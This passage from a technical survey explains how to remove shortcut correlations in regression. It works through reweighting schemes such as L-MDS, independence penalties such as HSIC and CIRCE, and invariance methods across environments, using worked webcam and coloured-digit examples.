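Xu and colleagues propose two weighting methods specifically for shortcuts in regression, L-MDS and F-MDS. Both smooth the counts over nearby target values and over similar attributes. MDS stands for multidimensional scaling, a technique for drawing a map from a table of distances. L stands for label, meaning the target, and F stands for feature.

#### Smoothing over nearby targets

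The first step applies LDS separately to each attribute value. For the webcams, every camera gets its own smoothed temperature histogram $\hat{p}_a(y)$, and each picture receives the factor

$$w_i^{\text{LDS}} = \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{a_i}(y_i)^{\alpha}}$$

This is an inverse weight when $\alpha = 1$ and a square-root weight when $\alpha = \tfrac12$. Xu and colleagues mostly use the square-root weight, with a bell-shaped kernel that spans five intervals and has a standard deviation of two.

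In the four-colour data, red digits have 10 training pictures per degree up to 45° and about 1.1 per degree beyond that. With one-degree intervals, this kernel raises the count just past 45° from 1.1 to about 4.4. By three degrees past the boundary, the smoothing has no effect.

#### Measuring the distance between attributes

The second step determines which attribute values are similar. L-MDS compares their target distributions using the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance by which one would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. For a single numerical target it equals the area between the two cumulative distributions $F_a$ and $F_{a'}$:

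$$D_{aa'} = W_1(\hat{p}_a, \hat{p}_{a'}) = \int \left|F_a(y) - F_{a'}(y)\right| dy$$

Xu and colleagues chose this measure because it accounts for how far apart the targets are. If one camera recorded only 0 to 5 °C and another only 6 to 11 °C, the distance is 6 °C. Measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence compare the two histograms at each temperature separately and are undefined when the histograms do not overlap.

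Multidimensional scaling then places each attribute value at a point $z_a$ in a plane so that the distances between points match the table $D$ as closely as possible. With 47 cameras, a plane can usually only approximate the distances in $D$.

#### Sharing counts between similar attributes

The third step turns the map into a table $K$ of how much each attribute value contributes to the counts of another:

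$$K_{aa'} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|z_a - z_{a'}\|^2 / 2\tau^2\big)}{\sum_{a''}\exp\!\big(-\|z_a - z_{a''}\|^2 / 2\tau^2\big)}$$

The bandwidth $\tau$ is the median distance between pairs of points. Division by the sum makes each row of the table add up to 1. The smoothed count for target interval $b$ and attribute $a$, and the corresponding factor, are

$$\tilde{n}_{(b,a)} = \sum_{a'} K_{aa'}\,n_{(b,a')}, \qquad w_i^{\text{MDS}} = \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_{(b_i,a_i)}^{\alpha}}$$

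Each example's final weight is the product $w_i = w_i^{\text{LDS}} \cdot w_i^{\text{MDS}}$, and training minimises the weighted absolute error. L-MDS needs only the training targets, so its weights can be calculated once before training.

#### A worked example

The following calculation, which is not a published result, uses the four colours to show how this affects a shortcut. It takes the four 45° ranges as intervals and leaves out the smoothing across their boundaries.

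Each colour has 450 pictures in its own range and 50 in each of the others. Turning red's distribution into blue's requires moving 400 of red's 600 pictures by 45°, so the distance is $45 \times 400/600 = 30$. Red is 60 from green and 90 from yellow. The colours fit on a straight line at 0, 30, 60 and 90, so the map reproduces all the distances exactly. The six pairwise distances are 30, 30, 30, 60, 60 and 90, which gives a bandwidth of 45.

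Red's kernel values are 1, 0.80, 0.41 and 0.14 before division, and 0.43, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.06 after it. Red's smoothed count in blue's range therefore includes 34% of blue's 450 pictures, plus shares of the 50 pictures from each of the other three colours. The table compares the resulting weights with those from the two simple schemes, using $\alpha = \tfrac12$ for L-MDS.

| Red pictures by range | Red's range | Blue's range | Green's range | Yellow's range |
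|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual count | 450 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed count | 220 | 186 | 120 | 73 |
| Share of red's weight, square-root | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Share of red's weight, L-MDS | 42% | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| Share of red's weight, inverse | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A red digit in blue's range contradicts the shortcut, so it should count for more. It is nine times rarer than a red digit in red's own range by the actual counts, but only 1.2 times rarer by the smoothed counts, because blue is the colour most similar to red and has many pictures in that range. This factor therefore gives the digit little of the extra weight it should have, and most of the extra weight it still gets comes from the first factor, which is computed for each colour separately.

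The combined weights still weaken the link between colour and angle. The average angle of the red pictures is 45° without weights, 68° with square-root weights and 79° with L-MDS, compared with 90° when colour and angle are independent. L-MDS falls between square-root weights and full inverse weights because of its formula. The two square-root factors would multiply to give the full inverse weight if no colour shared its counts. If all colours shared equally, the second factor would be the same for every picture in this dataset, leaving only square-root weights.

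Using $\alpha = 1$ in both factors would overcorrect. The first factor alone would balance the ranges, and the second would then shift red's average to about 111°, so red would predict large angles.

#### When sharing helps

Xu and colleagues justify sharing by arguing that similar attributes can supply evidence where data are sparse. They trained networks on three versions of the coloured digits, in which the colours had similar, partly similar or entirely different angle distributions. Colours with similar distributions were close together in the network's internal features, while colours with different distributions formed separate clusters. This experiment does not test whether plenty of blue digits at 60° can make up for a lack of red ones at that angle.

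The argument is strongest when two attribute values have almost the same target distribution. Suppose two harbours share a climate, and by chance one camera took two pictures at 5 °C and the other took six. The weights that make site and temperature independent should be the same for both cameras, and averaging the counts estimates those weights more reliably. Knowing which of the two harbours a picture shows also gives almost no help in predicting the temperature, so there is no shortcut between them to remove.

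The more the distributions differ, the more sharing works against the aim of the weights. The kernel does not adjust for this, because its bandwidth grows with the distances. If each colour had 300 pictures in its own range and 100 in each of the others, the distances would halve but red's row would stay the same. With only two attribute values, the row is always 0.62 and 0.38, however different their distributions are. For the pass and the harbour, this changes the pass's counts from 950 cold and 50 warm to about 610 and 390. A fixed bandwidth, in degrees, would make the method share a lot between the two harbours and very little between the pass and either of them.

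#### Distances from learned features

F-MDS replaces the table of distances and leaves the other steps unchanged. At regular intervals during training, it runs all the training examples through the network and records the internal features $h_i$, scaled to length 1. It then averages them for each attribute value and measures the distances between the averages:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} h_i, \qquad D_{aa'} = \|c_a - c_{a'}\|_2$$

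The weights therefore change as the network learns. The project page of the Yang AI Lab, which developed the method, also describes combining L-MDS's fixed weights with F-MDS's changing ones.

One argument for using features is that a model can only exploit differences it detects. If two cameras look the same to the network, it has to treat them as one, so their combined count is the one that matters. But averaging the features discards their spread. If the features changed in proportion to temperature, a camera that always recorded 15 °C would have about the same average as one that recorded 0 °C half the time and 30 °C the other half, even though the Wasserstein distance between their temperature distributions would be 15 °C.

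### Empty and nearly empty cells

Reweighting cannot supply missing combinations of attribute and target, because a weight only multiplies the loss of an existing example. In the two-site example, if the pass has no warm pictures, the only weights that would make site and temperature independent are those that discard all pictures from the pass or all warm pictures. L-MDS assigns a smoothed count to an empty cell, but the cell has no example to weight. Predictions for such cells can improve only indirectly, if the model relies less on the attribute because of what it learned from other cells.

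Nearly empty cells cause the opposite problem. Inverse weighting gives the only picture in one cell as much weight as all 500 pictures in another, so one faulty thermometer reading in the first cell can do as much harm as 500 in the second.

With a strong shortcut, the exact weights can be extreme. In the original two-feature example, where tint and temperature are both normally distributed with a correlation of $r$, the weight formula becomes

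$$w(s, y) = \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r^2(s^2+y^2) - 2r\,s\,y}{2(1-r^2)}\right)$$

Reweighting is least reliable when the shortcut is strongest. For $r = 0.9$, a picture with both values one standard deviation above average has a weight of 0.27, but if the temperature is one standard deviation below average instead, the weight is about 3,500. Once $r$ reaches 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite, so a few very unusual pictures dominate the result even in a huge dataset. Clipping the weights or using wide intervals avoids this, but leaves part of the link between the two values in place.

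### Models that fit every example

Reweighting the training data changes which examples a model fits most closely when it cannot fit them all. Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every example exactly. When they do, all the errors are zero, so multiplying them by different weights makes no difference.

In an extension of the webcam example, reweighting does not remove the shortcut. Each of the 2,000 training pictures has a unique mark, and the linear model has one extra parameter per mark. The model can fit every temperature exactly by using the marks to correct the errors left by scenery and site. Many combinations of parameters do this, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. That solution keeps the corrections small, so its weights on scenery and site are almost exactly those of ordinary least squares, 0.16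 and 0.76. Inverse weighting and GroupDRO reach the same solution. New pictures have none of these marks, so the error on balanced data is again 1.30.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove this for a broad class of methods, including any training procedure that assigns a weight to each example at every step and minimises the weighted average loss. The weights can be fixed, as in inverse weighting, or change over time, as in GroupDRO.

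Their basic theorem for regression covers linear models trained by gradient descent on squared loss. The input vectors must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. If the training loss goes to zero, the model converges to a solution that depends on the starting point and the training data but not on the example weights, because every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the proportions of that combination, but the parameters can only move in directions the inputs span, and exactly one of the points they can reach fits all the examples.

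A second theorem shows that the training loss goes to zero if each example's weight settles at some positive value and the learning rate is small. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, inverse weighting and GroupDRO all converged to the same linear model.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to extremely wide, fully connected neural networks. Under further conditions on the activation function, the parameters' starting values and the learning rate, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network on any new input converge as the width grows. Such networks behave almost like linear models because their parameters barely move during training. Ordinary networks change their internal features much more, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to them.

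#### Regularisation and early stopping

A penalty on the parameters can prevent an exact fit and so restore the influence of the weights, but only if it is strong. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$ despite the penalty, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods still agreed when the penalty was 0.1 but differed when it was 10.

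Stopping early also avoids an exact fit, but the theorems do not cover it because they describe the result of unlimited training. In the example with unique marks, a model trained with inverse weighting learns the weights on scenery and site about 200 times faster than it learns any of the marks. If training stops after the model has learned those two weights but before it learns the marks, the weights are close to 0.50 on scenery and 0 on site, so the model avoids the shortcut. With much longer training, they slowly return to 0.16 and 0.76.

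The classification experiments in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* broadly fit this account. On the blond-hair task, ERM and GroupDRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% when trained until they fitted the data perfectly. With early stopping, GroupDRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%. On Waterbirds, however, GroupDRO did better even after a perfect fit, with 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM, so weights can still have some effect in a real network. Zhai and colleagues also cite large comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods rarely did much better than ERM, even with early stopping.

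Retraining only the last layer can run into the same problem, even though that layer has few parameters. Yang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which first trains the whole network normally and then retrains the last layer with inverse weights. If the first stage has already fitted every training example, the last layer can use the same features to fit them all again, so the inverse weights have no effect. Retraining on examples that the first stage did not use would avoid this.

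The networks that Xu and colleagues trained on portraits and webcam pictures do not meet the conditions of the theorems, because they are convolutional and were trained with absolute error and a mild penalty for 400 passes through the data. Reweighting did affect them, since inverse weights raised the average error on UTKFace by about a year compared with ERM. The theorems are more useful as a reason to check training error. If a reweighted model's training error is close to zero in every cell, the weights have probably lost most of their influence, and stronger regularisation or an earlier stop is worth trying before a different set of weights.

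## Can the model be made independent of the attribute?

Some methods penalise or remove information about the attribute in the model's predictions or internal features, rather than reweighting the training data. Several work with continuous attributes, such as a camera's tint. The methods enforce different kinds of independence, and the wrong kind can make a model almost useless.

### Two kinds of independence

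Marginal independence, $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp s$, means the predictions have the same distribution for every value of the attribute. Conditional independence, $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp s \mid y$, requires this only among examples with the same true target.

For the webcams, marginal independence requires the predicted temperatures to have the same distribution at the mountain pass and the harbour. Perfect predictions would violate this condition because the pass is colder. Suppose the training temperatures average −1 °C at the pass and 23.5 °C at the harbour, with equally many pictures from each. If the predictions average $m$ at both sites, the mean absolute error is at least $|m+1|$ at the pass and $|23.5-m|$ at the harbour. These two errors add up to at least 24.5 °C, so the mean absolute error over all the training data is at least 12.25 °C.

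The two-feature example, with its training correlation of 0.9 between tint and temperature, shows the cost in full. The covariance between the prediction $w_x x + w_s s$ and the tint is

$$\text{Cov}(f, s) = 0.9\,w_x + w_s$$

Setting this to zero forces $w_s = -0.9\,w_x$, so any positive weight on the scenery requires a negative weight on the tint to cancel it. The conditional version requires only $w_s = 0$, because at a fixed temperature the scenery varies independently of the tint. The model can therefore use the scenery freely. The table gives the best linear model under each condition.

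| Condition | Weight on scenery | Weight on tint | MSE in training | MSE on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| Uncorrelated with the tint | 0.16 | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Uncorrelated with the tint at a given temperature | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The marginal condition leaves a model that is hardly better in training than always predicting the mean. A milder version, which adds $\gamma\,\text{Cov}(f,s)^2$ to the training loss, does not solve the problem. The best weight on the scenery stays at 0.16 for every $\gamma$, and only the weight on the tint falls, from 0.76 towards −0.14 as $\gamma$ grows. The lowest error on balanced data with this penalty is 0.73, when $\gamma$ is about 5.3 and the weight on the tint happens to be zero.

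### Adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a method known as DANN, which trains two networks against each other. A feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$ feeds a predictor ($\theta_y$), which estimates the target, and a second network ($\theta_d$), the adversary, which guesses where the example came from. Their losses are $L_y$ and $L_d$, and training looks for a balance point of

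$$E = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\,L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

The extractor and predictor lower $E$, while the adversary raises it by improving its guesses. The extractor therefore has to find features that help predict the target without helping the adversary.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the adversary lets ordinary training software do this. On the forward pass, the layer leaves the features unchanged. On the backward pass, which carries the corrections to the parameters, it multiplies them by −1. With a learning rate $\mu$, the extractor's update becomes

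$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

In the original version, the adversary guesses whether an example comes from the labelled dataset or from an unlabelled one collected where the model will be deployed. To remove a shortcut, it can instead guess which of 47 cameras took the picture. If the attribute $s$ is continuous, the adversary can be a regression model trained with squared error to estimate it. Such an adversary detects a feature only if the average of $s$ varies with it. If a feature shows that a camera's tint is extreme, but not whether it is red or blue, the adversary's best guess is still the overall average, so the extractor is not penalized for keeping the feature.

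DANN aims for marginal independence, so the limit of 12.25 °C for the two sites applies to it too. This may partly explain why its overall error was higher than ERM's on all four of Xu and colleagues' main datasets. Giving the adversary the true temperature as a second input would change the aim to conditional independence. The features would then have to reveal nothing about the camera beyond what the temperature already reveals.

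### Correlation and kernel penalties

A penalty can measure dependence directly, without a second network. The simplest uses the squared correlation between the prediction and the attribute:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\text{Corr}\big(f_\theta(X),\, s\big)^2$$

This works for a continuous attribute without dividing it into intervals, but it misses nonlinear relations. If a model predicts higher temperatures for cameras with a strong tint of either colour, the correlation between its predictions and the tint can be zero.

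The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also detects nonlinear relations. For $n$ examples, one table $K$ records how similar each pair's features are, and another table $L$ records how similar their attributes are. A bell-shaped function called a kernel turns each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1. A standard estimate is

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{tr}(K H L H)$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages from rows and columns. The result is large when pairs with similar features also tend to have similar attributes. With a bell-shaped kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two are independent. If the kernel is a plain product of the two values instead, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance. Nothing in the formula requires categories, so the attribute can be a number or a list of numbers.

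Penalising HSIC on the original training data would again enforce the marginal condition. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, avoid this by weighting both the loss and the penalty:

$$\min_{h,\phi}\; \sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}_u\big(\phi(X),\, s\big)$$

Here $\phi$ produces the features, $h$ turns them into a prediction, and the weights $u_i$ make the attribute and target independent. A perfect prediction is therefore also independent of the attribute in the weighted data. For the two-feature model, the weighted covariance between prediction and tint is $w_s$, so the penalty does not restrict the model's use of the scenery.

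To obtain weights for continuous variables, Zheng and Makar shuffle the targets and train a classifier to distinguish the shuffled pairs of target and attribute from the real ones. The classifier's odds that a pair is shuffled estimate the weight $p(y)\,p(s)/p(y,s)$. Like other reweighting methods, this one has trouble with extreme weights. They add the penalty partly because it makes the model less sensitive to noise in the weighted data.

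HSIC can overfit, so a network may look independent of the attribute on its training data but not on new data. Zheng and Makar therefore compare HSIC on a validation set with its values on 100 shuffled copies of that set, and discard settings where it is unusually high. They keep the best-performing model from the rest. Their check is lenient because, at a significance level of 0.001, it discards a model only when the evidence of dependence is very strong.

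Zheng and Makar's experiments do not include a continuous target. The closest is the severity of an eye disease, graded from 0 to 4, with artificial black patches on the images as the attribute. When the link between patches and disease reversed, their method scored 0.72 on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.68 for weighting alone. They write that their method "vastly outperforms" the others, but its lead over ordinary training is only about one standard error of its score (0.026).

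The method extends *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021), where the attribute is a label available only during training. The paper focuses on tasks where a robust model could in principle be as accurate as any other on the training distribution, so a penalty removes the shortcut without a lasting loss of accuracy there. In the webcam example, removing the shortcut does reduce that accuracy, because a model that uses only the scenery can never get its training error as low as the tint allows.

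### Regressing the attribute out of the features

A simpler approach, common in medical statistics, cleans the features before training. For each feature $h$, it fits a straight line to the attribute and keeps what is left over:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \hat{a} - \hat{b}\,s$$

For the scenery, the slope $\hat{b}$ is 0.9, so the cleaned feature is $x - 0.9\,s$. The best weight on it is 0.16, which gives the same model as the marginal condition, with an MSE of 0.97 in training and 0.75 on balanced data. The scenery is correlated with the tint only because both are correlated with temperature, so removing the part of the scenery that is correlated with the tint also removes most of the temperature signal.

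Including the target in the regression avoids this. The fit becomes $h \approx \hat{a} + \hat{b}\,s + \hat{c}\,y$, and we subtract only $\hat{b}\,s$. In the example, $\hat{b}$ is then zero, so the scenery is unchanged. If a reddish tint also made the grass look drier, so that $x = y + 0.5\,s + e$, the regression would give $\hat{b} = 0.5$ and the subtraction would restore $y + e$. Both versions handle continuous attributes, but they require the attribute of every new picture, whereas the penalties require it only during training.

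Removing an attribute can also put information about it into the features, a problem known as confound leakage. Suppose one feature records only whether a picture shows snow, as 0 or 1. Snow appears in 20% of the pictures and is a little rarer at sites with a redder tint, so the fitted line is $0.2 - 0.1\,s$. The cleaned feature is

$$\tilde{h} = \begin{cases} -0.2 + 0.1\,s & \text{without snow} \\ \phantom{-}0.8 + 0.1\,s & \text{with snow} \end{cases}$$

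The two ranges overlap only for tints about five standard deviations from the mean. A flexible model such as a decision tree can therefore recover the exact tint of almost every picture from $\tilde{h}$, although the original feature contained very little information about the tint. A model that then predicts from the tint alone has an MSE of 0.19 in training and 1.81 on balanced data. The correlation between $\tilde{h}$ and the tint is exactly zero, so checking it would not reveal the leak. A better check is to train a flexible model to predict the attribute from the cleaned features and test it on new data.

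### Why conditioning on a continuous target is difficult

With a categorical target, we can check conditional independence by comparing predictions within each class. But a continuous target normally takes each exact value only once, as *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) points out. A single picture taken at 14.37 °C cannot show whether predictions vary with the tint at that temperature. Any method has to use pictures taken at nearby temperatures and assume that the relation between predictions and tint changes smoothly with temperature.

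That assumption can fail in ways no test can rule out. He and colleagues give the example of two quantities that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two are independent once we know the third exactly, but they seem strongly related to anyone who doesn't look at that digit. They also cite a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters. If a test keeps its false alarm rate below a set limit for every continuous distribution where the variables are conditionally independent, it detects real conditional dependence no more often than that limit.

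He and colleagues attribute the practical failures of kernel tests largely to errors in estimating averages given the third variable, which make the tests report dependence too often. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, reduce this bias by splitting the data, using auxiliary data and choosing simpler functions where possible, but He and colleagues consider the problem far from solved. Someone who uses such a test to check a trained model may see dependence that isn't there and strengthen the penalty unnecessarily.

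Penalties are also harder to apply because networks train on small batches. A batch of 64 SkyFinder pictures has, on average, fewer than one picture per degree. Wider temperature intervals would hold more pictures, but temperature and camera could still be linked within each interval, and the penalty would then raise the loss for correct predictions.

#### The CIRCE penalty

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) designed a penalty called CIRCE for a continuous target and a continuous attribute in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*. It relies on a 1980 theorem by Daudin, which implies that it is enough to remove the target's influence from the attribute, without also removing it from the network's features, which change at every training step.

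In the two-feature example, the average tint at temperature $y$ is $0.9\,y$. We estimate this line once, before training, and then penalise the covariance between the prediction and the remainder of the tint:

$$\text{Cov}(f,\; s - 0.9\,y) = 0.19\,w_s$$

This is zero exactly when the model ignores the tint. CIRCE applies the same idea to many functions of the attribute at once:

$$\text{CIRCE} = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(\phi(X)) \otimes \psi(y) \otimes \big(\psi(s) - \mathbb{E}[\psi(s) \mid y]\big)\big]\Big\|^2$$

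Here $\phi(X)$ denotes the network's features, and $\kappa$ and $\psi$ each turn an input into a long list of functions of that input, such as its powers. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next, and the squared norm adds up the squares of the resulting averages. The factor $\psi(y)$ keeps opposite effects from cancelling when a model's predictions rise with the tint on cold days and fall with it on warm days.

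The regression of $\psi(s)$ on $y$ uses separate data and can draw on far more examples than a batch. Its error shrinks at best with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many. If the estimated slope were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the penalty would push the weight on the tint to −0.36 times the weight on the scenery. The best model with this ratio of weights would have an MSE of 0.69 in training and 0.53 on balanced data, instead of 0.50 on both. Ridge regression, which CIRCE uses for this step, tends to make slopes too small and so moves the penalty slightly towards the marginal condition.

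#### Experiments with continuous targets

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with two other penalties for conditional dependence. Like CIRCE, HSCIC is based on kernels, but it needs three times as many regressions and repeats two of them in every batch. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) regresses the features and the attribute separately on the target and uses the covariance between the residuals.

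One experiment closely resembles the two-feature example. The network had to estimate a shape's vertical position in a picture, and in training the horizontal position followed this target with some noise. The researchers also shifted each picture up or down at random without changing the recorded target, so the correct cue was noisy too. On test pictures where the two positions were unrelated, CIRCE did about as well as GCM when the penalty was strong, and better than HSCIC.

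In a second version, the recorded attribute was pure noise $\xi$, while the shape's actual horizontal position was $y + \alpha\,\xi^2$. This position was a good shortcut but was uncorrelated with $\xi$. GCM did poorly because it uses only the linear remainder. CIRCE did best because its functions include some that behave like $\xi^2$.

The third image experiment used photographs of 28 people. The target was the camera's angle to the face, and the attribute was the direction of the light. CIRCE did slightly better than HSCIC when each used its best penalty strength, and GCM was numerically unstable. In all three experiments, the researchers created the link between attribute and target themselves, and they did not compare CIRCE with reweighting.

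Making predictions independent of the attribute can greatly reduce accuracy on the training distribution. In two simulations with single-number variables, all three penalties made the predictions almost completely insensitive to the attribute, but the MSE rose from 0.0002 to about 0.197 in one and from 0.027 to about 1.168 in the other. Pogodin and colleagues normalised the data to a variance of 1. If that included the target, the predictions in the second simulation were worse than always predicting the mean, which has an MSE of 1 and is also independent of the attribute.

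#### Choosing the strength

A penalty raises the error on ordinary held-out data, so choosing its strength by that error favours setting it to zero. The table shows this for the two-feature model, with $\gamma$ times the squared covariance above added to the loss.

| Strength $\gamma$ | Weight on scenery | Weight on tint | MSE on ordinary data | MSE on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
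| 10 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A practitioner needs a validation set that is at least roughly balanced, or a separate measure of dependence such as the one Zheng and Makar use.

### Which condition fits the causal structure

The conditional condition works in the webcam example because temperature causes the scenery. In other tasks the input causes the target. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derive the right condition from this difference. Their goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that a prediction would stay the same if the attribute had been different and everything it does not influence had stayed as it was:

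$$f(X(s)) = f(X(s')) \quad \text{for all } s, s'$$

They prove that a counterfactually invariant model satisfies the following conditions.

| Causal structure | Condition |
|---|---|
| The target causes the input | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp s \mid y$ |
| The input causes the target, and a hidden common cause links attribute and target | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp s$ |
| The input causes the target, and the way people selected the data links attribute and target | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp s \mid y$ |

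The last row also requires that the attribute add no predictive information beyond its spurious link to the target. Age estimation belongs in the first row, because age causes wrinkles. Predicting a program's running time from its code goes in the causal direction.

One example from Veitch and colleagues is predicting how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. The text causes the votes, and the spurious attribute is how positive the review sounds. An invented numerical version shows why this case needs the marginal condition. Let the votes be $y = x + g$, where $x$ is how informative the text is and $g$ is how generously readers vote on reviews of that type of product. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, positivity $s$ always equals $g$, perhaps because book buyers both write more positive reviews and vote more generously.

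ERM predicts $x + s$ and makes no errors in training. A penalty on dependence given $y$ would not change this model, because a perfect prediction does not vary once $y$ is fixed. If positivity later becomes unrelated to generosity, the model's MSE is 2, the same as always predicting the mean. The marginal condition removes $s$ and leaves $x$, which gives an MSE of 1 in both training and deployment.

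Veitch and colleagues tested the distinction on classifiers of Amazon reviews. In one experiment the target caused the text, and they made common words such as "the" carry an artificial attribute. Changing the attribute altered 1.4% of the labels predicted by the model trained with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the marginal penalty, which also lost much of its accuracy. In a second experiment, on real differences in sentiment, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changed adjectives. When the text caused the target, the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy after the link between the attribute and the target changed.

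They also prove a guarantee that applies to regression with squared error. Under suitable conditions, the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest training error also has the lowest error among such models after the link changes. If the input causes the target and a hidden common cause creates the link, the common cause's effect on the target must add to that of the core features, as in the review example. The overall distribution of the target must also stay the same, and balancing a test set often changes it. The guarantee compares invariant models only with each other, and they all ignore even links that would hold in every deployment.

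#### Independence does not guarantee invariance

A model can satisfy the right independence condition and still respond to the attribute. Suppose $s$ is either $-1$ or $1$, and $x$ is normal with mean 0 and independent of $s$. The prediction $f = s\,x$ then has the same distribution for both values of $s$, so it is marginally independent of the attribute, yet changing $s$ reverses the sign of every prediction. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) argues that such cases are typical. For discrete variables, among all causal models that satisfy the required independences, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero, so a model chosen at random would almost never be counterfactually invariant. Training does not choose models at random, and the penalties reduced sensitivity to the attribute in Veitch and colleagues' experiments. Even so, a low penalty value cannot replace a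 test that changes the attribute and checks whether the prediction changes.

When someone can edit the attribute directly, the edits can also help remove the model's dependence on it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a text with a different value of the shortcut, for example by changing names and pronouns, while keeping the rest of the content the same. The method is for binary labels and a shortcut with known categories. In regression, averaging an ERM model's predictions over many edited tints would have the same effect as deleting the tint without refitting the model, so the weight on the scenery would still be too small.

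## Can data from several environments reveal which features are stable?

Data from several environments can expose a shortcut if the strength of its link to the target differs between them. An environment is a part of the data, such as one site, year or experiment. When a model is fitted separately in each environment, the shortcut's coefficient changes while a stable feature's coefficient stays the same. Most methods that compare environments require a label for each example's environment, but not a record of the shortcut attribute.

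In the two-feature webcam example, suppose the correlation between tint and temperature was 0.9 in the first year and 0.7 in the second, after the operator moved some of the cameras.

| Least-squares coefficient | First year | Second year | Both years pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tint, in a model with both features | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Scenery, in a model with both features | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
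| Tint alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Scenery alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the last row is constant. The coefficient of the scenery also changes when the model includes the tint, so identifying the stable feature requires comparing models with different sets of features, not just the coefficients of one large model.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. For every subset $S$ of the inputs, invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests whether one linear model holds in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. ICP then reports the inputs that all the accepted subsets have in common:

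$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ accepted}} S$$

In one example, a gene's activity varied more in gene-knockout experiments than in undisturbed cells, so ICP rejected the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for a second gene's activity, so ICP did not reject the subset with that gene.

The guarantee concerns false discoveries. If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes of the target and each test has a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, then

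$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The environments may differ in any way that doesn't change how the target depends on its direct causes. The differences must not come from intervening on the target itself, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

For the two years of webcam data, ICP accepts both the subset containing only the scenery and the empty subset. It accepts the empty subset because the temperature has the same distribution in both years. The two subsets share no inputs, so ICP returns no inputs. This is correct if the goal is to find what causes the temperature, since temperature causes the scenery and not the reverse. Someone who only wants predictions can use the most accurate accepted subset, which is the scenery.

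ICP is impractical for images because even twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and a single pixel is rarely a meaningful cause. Recent work has improved the method for tables of named variables. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) formulates the search as an optimisation problem. In its simulations, more environments allowed perfect recovery from considerably smaller samples. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) drops the linear model, but shows that several subsets can be invariant at once. The direct causes are the only minimal invariant subset if the environments meet certain conditions, and not otherwise. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan that allows neural networks and requires only that the noise average zero given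 the stable features.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted a method that could learn its own features from raw inputs such as pixels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single predictor $w$ is the best possible in every environment:

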